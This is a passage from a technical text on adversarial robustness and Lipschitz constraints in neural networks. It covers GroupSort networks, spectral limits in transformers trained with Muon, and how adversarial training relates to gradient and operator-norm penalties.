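The absolute value illustrates the difference. Let the first layer map $x$ to $(x/\sqrt2,\,-x/\sqrt2)$, which has a spectral norm of 1. Sorting gives $(|x|/\sqrt2,\,-|x|/\sqrt2)$, and a second layer with weights $(1/\sqrt2,\,-1/\sqrt2)$, also of norm 1, returns $|x|$. With ReLUs in place of sorting, the largest multiple of $|x|$ that a second layer of norm 1 can return is $|x|/2$.

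Anil and colleagues proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) noted that nobody had yet proved this for networks of a fixed depth. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proved a similar result for certain residual networks.

GroupSort comes close to recovering the linear case. If a GroupSort network outputs a single score, no layer is wider than the one before it, and every matrix has orthonormal rows, then the input gradient has length 1 at almost every input. This equals the product of the layers' spectral norms. The score of a correctly classified example is therefore a lower bound on its margin, though the margin can be larger because the gradient's direction still varies with the input.

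This requires fixing the norms, so there is no norm left to penalize. Robustness has to come from a training loss that gives the correct logit a large enough lead over its rivals. Anil and colleagues used a hinge loss with an adjustable target for this lead. The $\ell_\infty$ certificate in their paper sets the threshold too low, requiring only that the lead exceed $K\varepsilon/2$, where $K$ limits the change in each logit per unit of perturbation. An attack can lower the correct logit by $K\varepsilon$ and raise a rival by the same amount, so the lead has to exceed $2K\varepsilon$.

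Anil and colleagues report that GroupSort classifiers were more accurate and more robust than norm-limited ReLU classifiers. They used fully connected networks, whose weight matrices are much easier to keep orthogonal than those of convolutional networks.

### Spectral limits under AutoAttack

Researchers later extended GroupSort to convolutional networks whose layers are exactly orthogonal. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* reports a test of the best published model of this kind on CIFAR-10. The model's clean accuracy was 72.2%, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time.

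The comparison puts the orthogonal network at a disadvantage, because orthogonal layers limit $\ell_2$ changes and the attack had an $\ell_\infty$ budget. To certify an image against every such attack, the network would need an $\ell_2$ margin of about 1.74, which means a lead of about 2.5 if its Lipschitz constant were $\sqrt2$. Still, 8.4% is better than the 0.0% of a standardly trained Wide ResNet on the same test. Liang and Huang point out that the gain could come from the changed architecture rather than the smaller norms.

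They also tested penalties on ordinary architectures, including one suited to an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Their method, norm decay, penalizes either the $\ell_\infty$ norm or the $\ell_1$ norm of every layer. For a convolutional layer, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest sum of absolute kernel weights for any one output channel. They compared norm decay with weight decay and with singular value clipping, which caps the spectral norm. All three methods could improve accuracy on clean images but could also slightly reduce robustness, so changing the norm did not fix the problem in these networks. Batch normalization may explain part of this failure.

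### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues removed the normalization layers from transformers and enforced limits throughout training. Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so they scaled its dot products down further than usual, which gives it a finite Lipschitz bound as long as the activations stay bounded. They also replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, much as Cisse and colleagues had done.

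The optimizer turned out to matter for weight decay. Muon, a recent optimizer, adjusts each update so that all its singular values are about equal, which gives the update a spectral norm of at most the learning rate $\eta$. This growth and the shrinkage from weight decay balance at the norm $w$ that satisfies

$$w=(1-\eta\lambda)w+\eta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac1\lambda .$$

With Muon, weight decay imposes a hard limit of $1/\lambda$ on the spectral norm, for example 10 when $\lambda=0.1$. AdamW does not guarantee such a limit because it does not control the spectral norm of its updates.

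Newhouse and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW in 1,600 runs of small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 runs of small transformers on the works of Shakespeare. With either weight decay or spectral normalization, Muon gave a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. In a further CIFAR-10 comparison using Muon, spectral normalization and two kinds of spectral cap came within one percentage point of weight decay's accuracy, with a lower Lipschitz bound. These bounds use spectral norms rescaled for the width of each layer.

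A transformer trained on Shakespeare with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. Constraining the Lipschitz bound hurt performance much more in a 145-million-parameter transformer trained on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Limit on each layer's norm | Method | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
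|---|---|---|---|
| none (tuned baseline with normalization) | none | none | 39.4% |
| 1 | spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | spectral cap | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| 16 | spectral normalization, four times as much text | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

A bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to certify anything useful. It is probably also a poor guide to how the network actually behaves, since the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The limits did let the modified transformer train stably without normalization layers, and training diverged when the researchers removed the limits.

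Newhouse and colleagues measured adversarial robustness only on CIFAR-10, with two small fully connected networks that each had a clean accuracy of about 45%. The network trained using Muon with a spectral cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained using AdamW with weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. The capped network stayed more accurate as the $\ell_2$ budget grew. This is encouraging evidence for spectral limits in shallow networks, but the two networks also differed in optimizer, and the experiment does not test whether the transformers are robust.

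### What adversarial training penalizes

To find the penalty that would match adversarial training in a deep network, one can approximate the loss near an example by a straight line. For a small budget,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_* .$$

The dual norm appears for the same reason as in the linear model. Finlay and colleagues proved that training on one-step perturbations is equivalent, up to errors of order $\varepsilon^2$, to adding this term to the loss.

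For two classes and the cross-entropy loss, the penalty on one example equals

$$\varepsilon\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\|g(x)\|_* ,$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class and $g(x)$ is the gradient of the lead. In a linear model, $g(x)=w$ for every example, so $\|w\|_*$ comes out of the average and the penalty becomes a weight norm times the average probability of error. In a deep network, $g(x)$ depends on which units are active at $x$, so nothing comes out of the average.

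The approximation fails if the network is flat at an example but steep a short distance away. Multi-step adversarial training searches the neighbourhood and can find the steep part, which is one reason to prefer it to a gradient penalty when the allowed perturbation is large.

Finlay and colleagues combined one-step adversarial training with a penalty on the largest loss gradient in each batch. They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNeXt, a variant of the residual network. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation that PGD needed to cause an error, and the error rate at a length of 0.1.

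| Training | Median distance | Error at 0.1 | Largest loss gradient on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.09 | 54.0% | 85.2 |
| one-step adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.18 | 24.6% | 35.8 |
| one-step adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 0.30 | 13.5% | 32.1 |
| one-step adversarial, $\ell_2$, with gradient penalty and bounded logits | 0.56 | 12.1% | 9.2 |

Clean error was about 4% in every row, so penalizing the gradient at the data made the network several times more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. The last row is less certain because that network also passed its logits through a tanh function, which keeps them within a fixed range and could have made the gradient-based attack less effective. The error rate at 0.1 hardly improved, although the median distance nearly doubled.

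A penalty on the weight norms would have constrained these networks far less tightly. The product of the layers' norms ranged from $10^{12}$ to $10^{23}$, while the largest gradient of the undefended ResNeXt's outputs on the test images was 13.7.

### Operator norms at the data

Roth and colleagues derived an exact equivalence for one form of adversarial training. They considered networks with ReLUs or other piecewise linear activations and an attacker who tries to move the logits $z$ as far as possible from their original values, as measured by an $\ell_q$ norm. If no unit switches on or off within the perturbation budget, the logits change by exactly $J(x)\delta$, and

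$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_q=\varepsilon\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|J(x)v\|_q=\varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p,q}.$$

The quantity on the right is an operator norm, which generalizes the spectral norm to other ways of measuring inputs and outputs. When $p=q=2$, it is the largest singular value of $J(x)$. For a linear model with one score, it is the dual norm of $w$, so penalizing it gives the familiar penalty.

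Roth and colleagues also showed that the power method for $J(x)$ corresponds to a PGD attack. Each step of either algorithm passes a vector forwards through the network and then backwards. In the limit of a large step size, projected gradient ascent on this objective becomes the power method.

The equivalence depends on two assumptions that ordinary adversarial training does not satisfy. Large perturbations switch many units on or off, so the formula becomes an approximation. Standard adversarial training also chooses perturbations that maximize the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the label and responds mostly to changes that favour a wrong class. The objective Roth and colleagues analyze is closer to adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes any difference between clean and perturbed logits.

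Their experiments nevertheless support the link. In the networks they tested, adversarial perturbations aligned with the directions that $J(x)$ stretches most, and adversarial training reduced the singular values of $J(x)$. Both adversarial training and a direct penalty on the largest singular value made networks much closer to linear around the data, so the first assumption is more realistic for networks already trained in either way than for standard ones.

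The penalty at the data takes as much computation as PGD-based adversarial training, because each example needs its own forward and backward passes. A spectral penalty on the weights takes much less, since one calculation per layer serves the whole batch. Roth and colleagues expect such a global penalty to act mostly in parts of the input space that contain no data. Their ideal robust classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes, and a global penalty would mainly affect those sharp changes.

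### Why the weights alone are not enough

Two training objectives can have different values and still select the same network, as ridge regression and its robust counterpart do. So showing that no weight penalty equals the penalty at the data is not enough. A simple example shows that the two can also rank networks differently.

Suppose the input is a single number. Dataset A has a negative example at 0 and a positive one at 1, and dataset B has a negative example at 10 and a positive one at 11. Two networks, $f_A$ and $f_B$, both score the negative examples −1 and the positive ones 1, and both scores drop back to −1 somewhere between 1 and 10. $f_A$ rises steeply at 0.5 and 10.1, and $f_B$ at 0.1 and 10.5.

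With a budget of 0.3, $f_A$ is robust on dataset A and $f_B$ is not, because a small step from 0 takes the input past $f_B$'s boundary at 0.1. On dataset B, $f_B$ is robust and $f_A$ is not. The adversarial training loss is therefore lower for $f_A$ on dataset A and for $f_B$ on dataset B.

A weight penalty cannot reproduce this reversal. The two networks have the same loss on the unperturbed examples of both datasets, so only the penalty can separate them, and it depends on the weights, not the dataset. The penalty must therefore either favour the same network both times, which is wrong for one of the datasets, or be equal for both networks. The reversal cannot occur with two linear scores, because a linear score has the same slope near every example.

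The argument applies to any function of the weights, including spectral norms, path norms and the exact global Lipschitz constant, which is the same for $f_A$ and $f_B$ if their steep sections have equal slopes. A penalty defined as the extra loss that an attack causes on a fixed training set would also depend only on the weights, but its formula would contain the training examples, and computing it would mean attacking them.
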